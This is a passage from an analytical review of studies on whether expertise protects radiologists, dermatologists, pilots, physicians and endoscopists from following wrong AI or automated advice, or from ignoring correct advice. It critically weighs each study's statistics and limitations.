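Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' education in AI may have protected them. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and 14% of them answered both questions on a short AI quiz correctly, compared with only 25 of the roughly 9,000 people in Horowitz and Kahn's survey. But knowing about AI is different from knowing the subject on which it gives advice. An analyst can be an expert on Iranian politics and know nothing about machine learning.

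Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Japan and Sweden, and gave them the same aircraft task that the cadets later completed. Their index of "AI background" combined a quiz with questions about programming, using AI applications and hearing about AI from friends or the news.

People with the least AI background switched their answer after AI advice an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overestimate how much they know. On their account, complete beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and those who know more recognise its limits.

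The pattern may be real, but switching is not necessarily a mistake, because half of the possible recommendations were right. A switching rate of 25% could reflect over-reliance or more willingness to accept corrections. The upper end of the curve is also uncertain because so few people scored highly on the index.

The survey's closest measure of domain knowledge was performance in the five practice rounds. Each additional correct answer was associated with a drop of about 1.1 percentage points in switching after AI advice and 0.8 points after advice from a human analyst. People who did better at the task were slightly less open to advice from either source, much like Logg and colleagues' professionals. They were also less likely to switch in the easier rounds than in the harder ones, where they had less reason to trust their own judgment.

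Even the practice score is an imperfect measure of skill. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and guessing would produce 2.5, so many of the high scores must have been luck. Participants saw whether each practice answer was correct, and Horowitz and Kahn used the score to represent self-confidence. Someone who guessed all five correctly would have started the main task more confident but no better at identifying aircraft. The small drop in switching may therefore come from confidence, whether or not it was deserved.

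Knowledge of AI does not explain the group differences in the other two experiments. Logg and colleagues found that people who felt surer of what an algorithm was took less advice from both people and algorithms, but the professionals still gave advice less weight after the researchers adjusted for this. Kahn and colleagues found that AI background did not predict which cadets and civilians would follow wrong advice once they accounted for group membership. If West Point's teaching did protect the cadets, it did so through something that the index of AI background did not measure.

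## Radiologists shown wrong suggestions

Radiologists train for years to read scans, while the West Point cadets learned to identify aircraft from a short set of instructions, so radiologists are a better test of whether long experience protects people from wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. They made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose.

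### Twenty-seven radiologists and a simulated AI

The radiologists had to give each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from 1 for a normal image to 5 for one that strongly suggests cancer. Separate codes cover incomplete examinations and cancers already confirmed by biopsy. The category helps doctors decide what to do next, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), but it is not a diagnosis.

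Eleven of the 27 radiologists were inexperienced, 11 were moderately experienced and five were very experienced. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) gives the groups' average experience as 2.8, 5.4 and 15.2 years. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms. The suggested category was correct for the first 10 but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Group | Accuracy with right suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions | Drop in percentage points |
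|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Even the very experienced radiologists were 37 points less accurate when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right. Their drop was about three-fifths the size of the inexperienced group's, which supports the weak form of the claim. It is incompatible with the strong form if the two sets of mammograms were equally difficult, because radiologists who ignored the suggestions would then have been about as accurate on both. Dratsch told RSNA that he had expected wrong suggestions to influence less experienced radiologists but was surprised that they also affected highly experienced ones.

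The most and least experienced groups were less than three points apart when the suggestions were right, but almost 26 points apart when they were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than either of the other groups to follow a suggestion that was too high on the scale.

All five very experienced radiologists must have been less accurate when the suggestion was wrong, because their scores varied too little for the drop in the average to hide an exception. In a group of five, nobody can be more than two standard deviations from the average. With wrong suggestions, the standard deviation was 9.1 points, so the best of them was right at most 64% of the time. With right suggestions, it was 4.2 points, so the worst was right at least 73% of the time.

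A simple model gives a rough idea of how often the radiologists deferred to the suggestions. Suppose that a radiologist adopts the suggestion on a share *f* of the mammograms, regardless of what they think themselves, and uses their own judgement on the rest, where they are right with probability *u*. Their accuracy is then

$$\text{with right suggestions: } f + (1-f)u \qquad \text{with wrong suggestions: } (1-f)u$$

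The difference between the two is *f*, so the drops in the table imply that inexperienced radiologists deferred on about 60% of mammograms, moderately experienced ones on 57% and very experienced ones on 37%. The same equations give unaided accuracies of about 49%, 57% and 72%. These figures are only illustrative, because real radiologists don't defer at random.

The radiologists over-relied on the suggestions in individual cases, but on these figures, those with little experience could still have been better off with the advice than without it. The suggestions in the main set were right 70% of the time, which is better than the inexperienced radiologists would have done alone and about as well as the very experienced ones would have done. Deferring would have raised the inexperienced group's overall accuracy from about 49% to 62% and left the very experienced group's almost unchanged at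 just over 70%.

### How much the experiment proves

The experiment's main weakness is that the radiologists did not also read the same mammograms without suggestions. If the mammograms with wrong suggestions happened to be harder, accuracy would have fallen anyway. But if the suggestions had no effect on the very experienced radiologists, difficulty alone would have to explain why they classified 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestions were right and less than half when they were wrong. Difficulty also does not readily explain why inexperienced radiologists were drawn towards categories that were too high.

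The size of the effect in hospitals is much less certain. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) notes that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The 10 correct suggestions at the start were also meant to build trust. On the other hand, the frequent errors may have made the radiologists more suspicious, so they might be less alert to mistakes by software that is rarely wrong. The experiment included only five very experienced radiologists, so it gives a rough estimate of how much protection experience provides.

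### Skin cancer diagnoses before and after advice

An earlier study of skin cancer avoids the problem of unequal difficulty, because participants diagnosed each image before they saw any advice. Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, recruited 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists. Participants chose one of seven diagnoses for each lesion, then saw the probability that an AI system gave to each diagnosis and could change their answer.

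This advice raised average accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. The least experienced participants changed 26.0% of their diagnoses, and the experts changed 14.7%. Tschandl and colleagues grouped participants by years of experience with dermatoscopy, the examination of skin through a special magnifier, and used short tests to check that their skills matched their reported experience.

When experts' first diagnosis differed from the AI's top choice, they changed it 29.8% of the time if they seemed confident and 53.9% if they did not. The researchers inferred confidence from how quickly the experts answered, which is an imperfect measure. Confident experts were usually right already, and the advice did not improve their accuracy. Tschandl and colleagues therefore suggest that experts should ignore the AI when they are confident, and by that standard these experts discounted its advice too little.

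In a follow-up with 155 participants, the researchers tested faulty advice by rearranging the AI's probabilities to favour a random wrong diagnosis whenever its top choice was correct. Normal advice had improved participants' accuracy by a median of 9.5 percentage points, but the faulty advice reduced it by 6.3 points. Every experience group was vulnerable, including the 14 people with more than 10 years of experience.

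The loss was much smaller than in the mammogram experiment, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Tschandl and colleagues compared people's accuracy with and without advice, whereas Dratsch and colleagues compared accuracy with right advice and with wrong advice. Participants in the skin cancer study had also committed to an answer first, which can reduce the influence of advice. A randomly chosen diagnosis is also sometimes implausible, while a slightly wrong BI-RADS category can be hard to rule out.

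Participants who rejected the AI's top choice may still have considered its advice. In the main study, they typically kept a diagnosis that differed from the AI's top choice only if the AI ranked it second or third.

### Cancers that the software does not mark

Software can also mislead a radiologist by failing to mark a cancer. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues investigated this in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (2013), which reanalysed a British study of computer-aided detection, an older type of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Fifty professionals, including 30 radiologists, had read 180 mammograms with and without the marks. The original researchers had found no significant effect on the average reader, which could suggest that the professionals ignored the software.

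Povyakalo and colleagues suspected that the average hid opposite effects on different readers. They measured each reader's skill as the share of cancer cases the reader recalled for further tests minus the share of healthy women the reader recalled. Someone who recalled women at random would score 0, and a perfect reader would score 1. The 50 professionals scored between 0.37 and 0.76 without the software.

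The software slightly helped the 44 less skilled readers with the 45 easier cancers, raising the share they found by 1.6 percentage points. But it appeared to hinder the six most skilled readers, whose detection of the 15 difficult cancers fell by 14.5 points, from about 40% without the software to 26% with it. The less skilled readers found 29% of these cancers without it. The software correctly marked only four of the 15, so it usually gave readers no reason to look again.

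If this result is real, it counts against even the weak form of the claim, because the most skilled readers lost the most. However, Povyakalo and colleagues were exploring the data and chose the dividing lines between groups after seeing the results. The 14.5-point drop amounts to about 13 decisions. Some of the drop may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of people who do unusually well once to do less well the next time. The researchers think regression probably had little effect, because readers' skill scores were not significantly related to the share of cancers they found (*p* = 0.08). But they chose the six readers partly for their success without the software, so some regression is hard to rule out.

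The reanalysis also does not firmly establish that missing marks caused the drop. When Povyakalo and colleagues separated the cancers that the software had marked correctly from those it had not, they found no statistically significant effect on the six readers for either set of cancers. Two earlier studies by members of the team provide better support. They included many cancers that the software had failed to mark, and radiologists found significantly fewer cancers with the software than without it.

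A newer eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, had a similar result. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the study shows that a missing prompt can mislead professional readers, but not how often they would encounter one at work.

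AI can still improve screening overall. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard system of two readers. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI. But the trial compared two ways of organising screening, so it cannot show how individual radiologists responded when the AI was wrong.

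### Newer comparisons of experience levels

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, report a result that seems to support the view that trained clinicians are immune to wrong suggestions. Their software highlights behaviours in a child's medical notes that match the official criteria for autism, and suggests whether the child is autistic. Eleven clinicians who had completed their medical training and 10 who had not each reviewed four real cases, two of them with the software.

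Overall, the clinicians were right in 62.5% of cases when the software was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. Trainees' accuracy fell from 69% to zero, but trained clinicians did slightly better with wrong suggestions (67%) than with right ones (56%).

These percentages come from very few decisions, only ten of which involved wrong suggestions. Trainees got none of their four right. Trained clinicians got four of their six right, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between 22% and 96%. The wrong suggestions came from two cases. In one, the researchers had accidentally left a sentence in the notes stating that the child had autism, although the software suggested otherwise. Only two of the six clinicians who saw that suggestion were correct. Leroy and colleagues therefore provide some evidence that trainees are more vulnerable to wrong suggestions, but very little that trained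 clinicians are immune.

Other studies differ on how much experience matters. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers, who also trusted AI less. But *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), a mammography pilot study, found no significant difference in errors across levels of mammography experience. A pilot can easily miss a moderate difference, so this is weak evidence that experience has no effect.

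Experience may help in more than one way. Radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) sometimes changed a BI-RADS category because the AI flagged something they had missed, and sometimes because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. A more experienced radiologist should miss less and have better reason to trust their own judgement.

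Very experienced readers resisted false alarms in a test of commercial software that looks for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read the same 20 scans with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. The software raised at least one false alarm on half the scans.

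At the places where the software raised false alarms, the three inexperienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 ratings that there was no aneurysm when they read without the software, but in only seven when they read with it. They recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these places with the software, compared with nine without it. The three very experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 ratings both times, and recommended six MRI scans with the software and eight without it.

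This is better evidence of resistance than the autism study provides, because the same people read the same scans under both conditions. But there were only three readers, all very experienced, and individual changes could cancel out and leave the total unchanged. The false alarms also marked specific places on the scan, where a specialist could look for a harmless explanation such as a looping blood vessel. Radiologists have no similarly simple way to check a BI-RADS category they disagree with.

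The very experienced readers did not completely ignore the software. Kim and colleagues had instructed everyone to look at its marks first, and these readers averaged 118 seconds per scan with the software and 154 without it. Two of the nine radiologists also said they would feel compelled to follow up on a finding the AI flagged, even if they doubted it, because of the possible legal consequences. A false alarm could therefore lead to further tests without changing the radiologist's opinion of the scan.

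## Pilots and physicians with contrary evidence in view

Pilots can check a doubtful warning more easily than radiologists can check a suggested mammogram category, because a false reading on one cockpit instrument will usually conflict with readings on others. If expertise ever protects people from bad advice, it should do so when they can see evidence that contradicts the advice.

### A false fire warning

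In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in a flight simulator. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the flights, which ran from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The system that shows engine readings and warnings displayed a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could show whether an engine was on fire.

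Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to keep the engine running.

The shutdowns were errors by the pilots' own standard, because in the questionnaire they rejected the reasoning that shutting down an engine is justified since an unnecessary shutdown is less dangerous than a fire left to burn. No comparison group flew without the message, but pilots rarely shut down a healthy engine for no reason, so the message almost certainly caused the shutdowns. This makes them a clear case of over-reliance by people working in their own field.

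When the pilots described how they had decided, they were likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. The message may have affected what they thought they saw at the time, or they may have filled in a sensible reason later. Either way, a pilot could honestly report having checked the other instruments without having done so. This is a problem for any survey that asks professionals whether they verify their software's output, and it may help explain why experts believe that algorithms don't influence them.

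Mosier and colleagues also tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. However, the researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. The result is better evidence that professionals differ in their checking habits than that managers can instill those habits by holding people accountable.

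Aviation Today mentions a separate study in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the engine's condition automatically. The article doesn't describe what the other instruments showed, so it is hard to say how many of the shutdowns were mistakes. But the difference suggests that pilots with similar training can act quite differently depending on how much of the diagnosis their equipment does.

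Mosier later argued in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* that technology has changed what good judgement in a cockpit requires. She wrote that pilots must now rely mainly on coherence, which means checking that the available information fits together. A fire message without any other sign of fire fails this test. Years of flying may have taught a pilot what an engine fire looks like, but that knowledge helps only if the pilot compares the message with the other indicators before acting.

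### Did they look, or did they look and disbelieve?

A pilot who follows a false message may never have checked the other instruments, or may have seen them and believed the message anyway. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka sets out both explanations and describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates that makes the first plausible.

The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while also watching four gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Across 100 events, the aid gave the wrong instruction for six and failed to announce another six. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and the map were always accurate, so they should have ignored the aid's advice whenever it conflicted with the gauges or the map.

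On average, the students followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Almost a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. Students with the aid also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Since everyone had the same gauges, the most likely explanation is that students with the aid checked the gauges less often.

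They followed the aid when it was wrong even though they did not think it was nearly perfect. They estimated that its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. Its correct prompts prevented more errors than its mistakes caused, and the same was probably true of the suggestions for the less experienced radiologists.

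The students followed about 65% of the wrong instructions, and the pilots almost always followed the one false fire message. Both groups were vulnerable, but the two experiments differ too much to show which was more so, or whether experience makes people more gullible. A fire warning is much more alarming than a prompt to press a button, and the students had six chances to resist while the pilots had one.

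### Adding a second person

Airliners normally have two pilots, but the second may not catch what the first misses. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely as individuals to follow automated instructions that conflicted with other information, and just as likely to miss events that the automation did not report.

Two people checking independently should miss less than one, so the crew members may not have been checking independently. Aviation Today reports Skitka's explanation of automation bias, which is that people tend to make less effort in a group than alone and may treat a computer as another member of the group. This could also explain why crew members might not check independently, because a second pilot gives the first another reason to assume that someone else is watching the gauges.

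Training was more useful, but only for one type of error. Participants who were taught about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions but missed as many unreported events as before. This makes sense, because trained people can question a specific instruction but have nothing to prompt them to check when an alert is missing. The European AI Act's requirement that human overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias may therefore help more with false alarms than with problems the software overlooks.

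### Sixty patients with false labels

Pilots may not look at the instruments that contradict a warning, but some experiments make the contrary evidence hard to avoid. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat a series of fictitious patients and told them after each decision whether the patient had recovered.

The researchers recruited the physicians through Prolific, an online survey platform, and identified them by their stated profession. The physicians averaged 13.1 years of professional experience in the first experiment and 10.6 in the second. General medicine was the most common specialty in both.

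Each physician imagined treating a rare disease, the invented Lyndsay syndrome, with a drug still under development. They saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug, and so more likely to benefit, and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and then saw the outcome. The labels were false, because both groups responded to the drug identically.

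After the last patient, the physicians rated how effective the drug had been for each group, from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective). The correct answer depends on how much the drug improves the chance of recovery:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \text{recovery rate with the drug} - \text{recovery rate without the drug}$$

In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so its effectiveness was 50. In the second, 70% recovered whether or not they took it, so its effectiveness was 0.

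| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| True effectiveness for both groups | 50 | 0 |
| Share of "highly sensitive" patients treated | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| Share of "lowly sensitive" patients treated | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Effectiveness rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating for "lowly sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

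Physicians gave the drug more often to patients the AI labeled "highly sensitive", by 34 percentage points in the first experiment and 41 in the second. Their ratings also differed between the two groups, by about 19 and 20 points. The label was the only difference between the patients, so physicians who ignored the AI would have treated both groups alike. If the differences in treatment followed a bell curve across physicians, roughly four out of five treated "highly sensitive" patients more often, so a few very trusting physicians are unlikely to explain the averages.

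The false label would have harmed patients in the first experiment, where the drug worked. The average physician treated about ten fewer "lowly sensitive" patients than "highly sensitive" ones. The drug raised a patient's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so this gap would have meant about five fewer recoveries per physician.

### How the label shaped the evidence

The physicians controlled part of the evidence they saw, because each patient showed them something about recovery either with the drug or without it, depending on whether they treated that patient. The label influenced whom they treated, so it also influenced what they could learn. The average treatment rates and the programmed recovery rates roughly indicate what a typical physician would have seen.

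| Experiment and label | Recoveries among treated patients | Recoveries among untreated patients | Total recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, "highly sensitive" | 18.8 of 26.8 | 0.6 of 3.2 | 19.4 of 30 |
| Experiment 1, "lowly sensitive" | 11.7 of 16.7 | 2.7 of 13.3 | 14.4 of 30 |
| Experiment 2, "highly sensitive" | 16.4 of 23.5 | 4.6 of 6.5 | 21.0 of 30 |
| Experiment 2, "lowly sensitive" | 7.7 of 11.0 | 13.3 of 19.0 | 21.0 of 30 |

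In the first experiment, patients the AI labeled "highly sensitive" recovered more often overall because physicians gave more of them a drug that worked. A physician who looked only at which group did better would have concluded that the AI had classified the patients correctly, although the physician's own decisions had produced the difference.

The physicians also had very little evidence about how "highly sensitive" patients would have done without the drug. A physician who left only three of them untreated had about a 51% chance of seeing none recover, and could then reasonably calculate an effectiveness of 70 − 0 = 70. Others would have seen at least one recovery and calculated a much lower figure, so chance alone should not have raised the group's average from 50 to 69.5. Still, a physician who treated nearly all the patients with that label could easily misjudge how well the drug worked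 for them.

The ratings for "lowly sensitive" patients in the first experiment support this explanation. Physicians treated slightly more than half of these patients, which gave a good comparison between treated and untreated cases, and the average rating of 51 was almost exactly right.

In the second experiment, however, physicians overrated the drug despite seeing a good mix of treated and untreated patients. Among patients labelled "lowly sensitive", the typical physician saw 11 treated and 19 untreated, and 70% of each recovered. The correct effectiveness rating was therefore 0, but the average was 47.2. Physicians also rated the drug about 20 points higher for the "highly sensitive" group, although both labelled groups had the same total number of recoveries. They may have focused more on recoveries that followed treatment, which were about twice as common in that group, or let the label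 influence their ratings.

In both experiments, physicians who gave the drug to more "lowly sensitive" patients tended to rate it as more effective for those patients (*r* = 0.40 and 0.57, where 1 is a perfect relationship). For "highly sensitive" patients, the relationship was weaker in the second experiment and not statistically significant in the first. Vinas and colleagues think differences in treatment led to differences in the ratings, but acknowledge that their design cannot prove it. Physicians who already believed the drug worked would also have prescribed it more often.

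Perhaps the most surprising result is how little the ratings depended on the drug. Physicians gave average ratings of 69.5 and 51 to the useful drug, which added 50 percentage points to the recovery rate, and 67.6 and 47.2 to the useless one, which added nothing. The experiments used different physicians, but the average ratings for the two drugs were still clearly close.

Only part of this second error should be attributed to the AI. Even without an algorithm, people often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, a mistake psychologists call an illusion of causality. The evidence of the AI's influence is the roughly 20-point difference between the two labels, not the full distance from 0 to 67.6.

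### Physicians and the general public

Vinas and colleagues had run a similar pair of experiments with anonymous internet users in 2025. Those participants also gave the treatment more often to patients labeled "highly sensitive", rated it as more effective for them, and did not learn from the patients' recoveries that the labels were false. Physicians showed the same pattern, which suggests that medical training does not remove the problem.

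Expertise could still reduce the influence of algorithmic advice, because effects with similar patterns can differ in size. The later experiments also replaced members of the public with physicians and, at the same time, explicitly described the classification as the work of an AI. If physicians were more resistant in general but gave more weight to an AI, the two effects could cancel out. The studies are therefore evidence against the claim that experts are immune, but they don't show whether experts are less easily influenced than other people.

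The physicians' opinions of AI made no clear difference either. After seeing 60 patients in the first experiment, they rated the worthless classification 3.65 out of 5 for reliability, on average. The gap in how often they treated the two groups was not detectably smaller among those who rated it lower, and neither positive nor negative attitudes towards AI in general had a significant effect. The researchers suggest that people may also have automatic attitudes that questionnaires don't detect. A simpler possibility is that physicians who doubted the labels had nothing better to go on when they saw a new patient.

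### Can an invented disease test a physician's expertise?

The main objection to these experiments is that following the AI may have been reasonable. No physician knew anything about Lyndsay syndrome, so their clinical knowledge gave them no grounds for questioning the label. Real patients have medical histories, other illnesses and symptoms that change over time, any of which might lead a doctor to doubt a classification. The instructions also did not say whether the AI system had been tested. Vinas and colleagues think the physicians probably assumed it had, and note that doctors learn to follow established classifications and protocols unless they have a strong reason not to.

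They reply that the recoveries should have given the physicians such a reason. Even if following the label made sense when deciding whom to treat, the physicians should have based their final ratings on what happened to the patients, but the label affected those ratings too.

This is a good reply, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the evidence from 60 patients was noisy. In the first experiment, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 14 percentage points between the two groups' recovery rates among treated patients. A physician who started with good reason to trust the AI could therefore have kept believing in a modest difference without ignoring the evidence. The treatment rates are even easier to defend, because they include the first few patients, when physicians had only the label to go on.

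The reply is stronger for the useless drug. Chance would make physicians' estimates vary around 0, and because the scale had no negative numbers, it might raise the average to about 10. Chance could not produce an average of 67.6, though the illusion of causality probably explains part of that figure.

The invented disease also limits what the experiments can show about experts' immunity, because that claim concerns advice in their own field. Comparing treated and untreated patients to judge a treatment is part of medicine, but many doctors rely on clinical trials and seldom make the comparison themselves. Vinas and colleagues suggest that physicians with strong research training might do better, and that describing a system as experimental might make all physicians pay closer attention to the outcomes. The West Point cadets were similarly warier of an adviser that was still being tested.

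The physicians are therefore fairly weak evidence about how specialists would respond when software misclassifies a disease they know well. The pilots are stronger evidence, because engine fires were part of their job, they knew which other signs to look for, and they agreed afterwards that the message should not have been enough to make them shut down the engine. Their shutdowns are hard to reconcile with the idea that experts ignore software in their own field, even though the experiment used a simulator and a type of warning that pilots learn to take very seriously.

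Neither experiment tested what professionals do with correct advice that conflicts with their own judgement. A pilot who obeys a false fire warning might still reject a good recommendation about a route, where the decision is less urgent and the pilot has a preference of their own.

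## Specialists who overrule correct advice

Endoscopists, the doctors who examine the gut with a camera, often keep a wrong diagnosis even when software suggests the right one. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues studied 22 endoscopists as they assessed videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Four were classed as experts, based on their years of experience with the condition and their expertise in treating its early cancers. The software overlaid a heat map on tissue it classified as cancerous or precancerous.

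In 165 of 1,034 decisions (16%), the examiners disregarded a correct suggestion from the AI and reached a wrong diagnosis. In 154 of these, the examiner's first diagnosis was wrong and stayed wrong. In the other 11, the examiner switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one, perhaps because watching the video again prompted second thoughts.

The published counts show how each group responded.

| | Experts | Non-experts |
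|---|---|---|
| Wrong first diagnoses corrected when the AI was right | 16 of 57 (28%) | 70 of 183 (38%) |
| Right first diagnoses abandoned when the AI was right | 5 of 183 (3%) | 6 of 457 (1%) |
| Right first diagnoses abandoned when the AI was wrong | 5 of 18 (28%) | 15 of 52 (29%) |
| Accuracy before seeing the AI's suggestion | 71% | 68% |
| Accuracy after seeing it | 74% | 75% |

Roser and colleagues report that when the AI was right, experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to change a right diagnosis to a wrong one, and non-experts were more likely to change a wrong diagnosis to a right one (*p* = 0.042 for both). Both results seem to come from one test of the 97 diagnoses that changed while the AI was right. Experts made 21 of those changes, five of them from right to wrong, and non-experts made 76, six of them from right to wrong. Fisher's exact test, which suits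 such small counts better, gives *p* = 0.056. Like the original test, it treats repeated decisions by the same person as independent.

The tables also attribute 282 decisions to experts, but four people judging 48 videos each before and after advice would make only 192. The study is therefore weak evidence that experts reject more correct advice than non-experts do. It is better evidence that both groups often reject correct advice, since each kept most of its wrong diagnoses when the AI was right.

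Examiners lost accuracy by rejecting the advice. The AI was right in 85% of the cases, while the examiners' final accuracy was 74%, so always adopting its suggestion would have gained them about 11 percentage points. Roser and colleagues suggest that "blind trust" would have corrected about 16% more cases overall, but this figure does not subtract the 55 decisions that examiners got right when the AI was wrong.

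In later interviews, examiners often could not say why they had disregarded the AI, except that its suggestion "did not feel right". Roser and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, but they did not test whether examiners would have accepted the same suggestion from a colleague. Experts were more confident than non-experts with or without the AI's help, and this confidence could explain their reluctance even if they had no particular dislike of software. They also rated the system's usability higher than non-experts did (85.6 out of 100 versus 73.5), although their accuracy improved less.

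### Giving the AI too little weight and still moving too far

The endoscopists chose between two diagnoses, so their answers cannot show changes of opinion too small to make them switch. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists for probabilities instead. The radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's probability for each condition, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because many of the conditions have no definitive test.

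The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's narrowed by 18.3%, so they did not ignore it, but their average accuracy did not improve. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, made them more accurate, which supports the argument that experts have useful information of their own.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with those of someone who combined all the evidence correctly. They worked with odds, meaning the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. In simplified form, their model is

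$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b\,\log(\text{strength of the AI's evidence}) + d\,\log(\text{odds without the AI})$$

The strength of the AI's evidence is the probability of its prediction if the patient has the condition, divided by the probability of the same prediction if the patient does not. A person who weighs everything correctly has *b* = *d* = 1. If *b* is smaller than *d*, the person gives the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect.

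To estimate these weights, the researchers needed answers from the same radiologist about the same patient with and without the AI. One group of 33 radiologists saw each patient four times, at least two weeks apart, and another group of 35 read each X-ray first without the AI and then with it. The researchers used the answers given without the AI as a proxy for the radiologist's own evidence. They used a machine-learning model to estimate how likely each condition was, given both that answer and the AI's prediction. In the model that fitted best, *d* was close to 1 and *b* was smaller, so the radiologists under-weighted the AI.

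They also wrongly treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own. The AI and the radiologist look at the same X-ray and may both be reacting to the same shadow. If so, the AI's prediction gives the radiologist less new information than it would give someone who had not seen the image. Correlated errors can lower the best weight on advice for the same reason.

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, or odds of 0.25. Taken alone, the AI's prediction is four times as likely when the condition is present as when it is absent. But the radiologist has already noticed most of what the AI's prediction is based on, so the prediction justifies multiplying the odds by only 1.5.

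| How the radiologist treats the AI's evidence | Final probability |
|---|---|
| Allows for the overlap and gives it full weight (correct) | 27% |
| Allows for the overlap but gives it half weight | 23% |
| Assumes independence and gives it full weight | 50% |
| Assumes independence and gives it half weight | 33% |

Someone who only under-weights the AI moves in the right direction but not far enough, so the advice can help less than it should but cannot make their decisions worse. Ignoring the overlap can lead someone to move too far. The last radiologist in the table makes both errors and ends up above 27%, despite giving the AI only half the weight its apparent strength deserves.

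This helps explain why the AI improved some decisions and worsened others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, but less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. The predictions also improved the decisions of radiologists who had been unsure, and worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that the condition was absent. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, given the errors radiologists make in combining the evidence, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist working without it. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would benefit from using both.

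The radiologists gave the AI's advice too little weight, but apparently not because they had a low opinion of the software. They had studied 50 examples of its output and seen figures on its accuracy, and only 16% said afterwards that it was inaccurate. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists relied too much on wrong suggestions, so radiologists can give advice too much weight as well as too little.

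### Whether to use advice, and how far to move

The 18.3% figure is an average, so it does not show how often the radiologists changed their judgments at all. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) describe an "activation-integration" model, in which a person first decides whether to use the advice and then how much to change their judgment.

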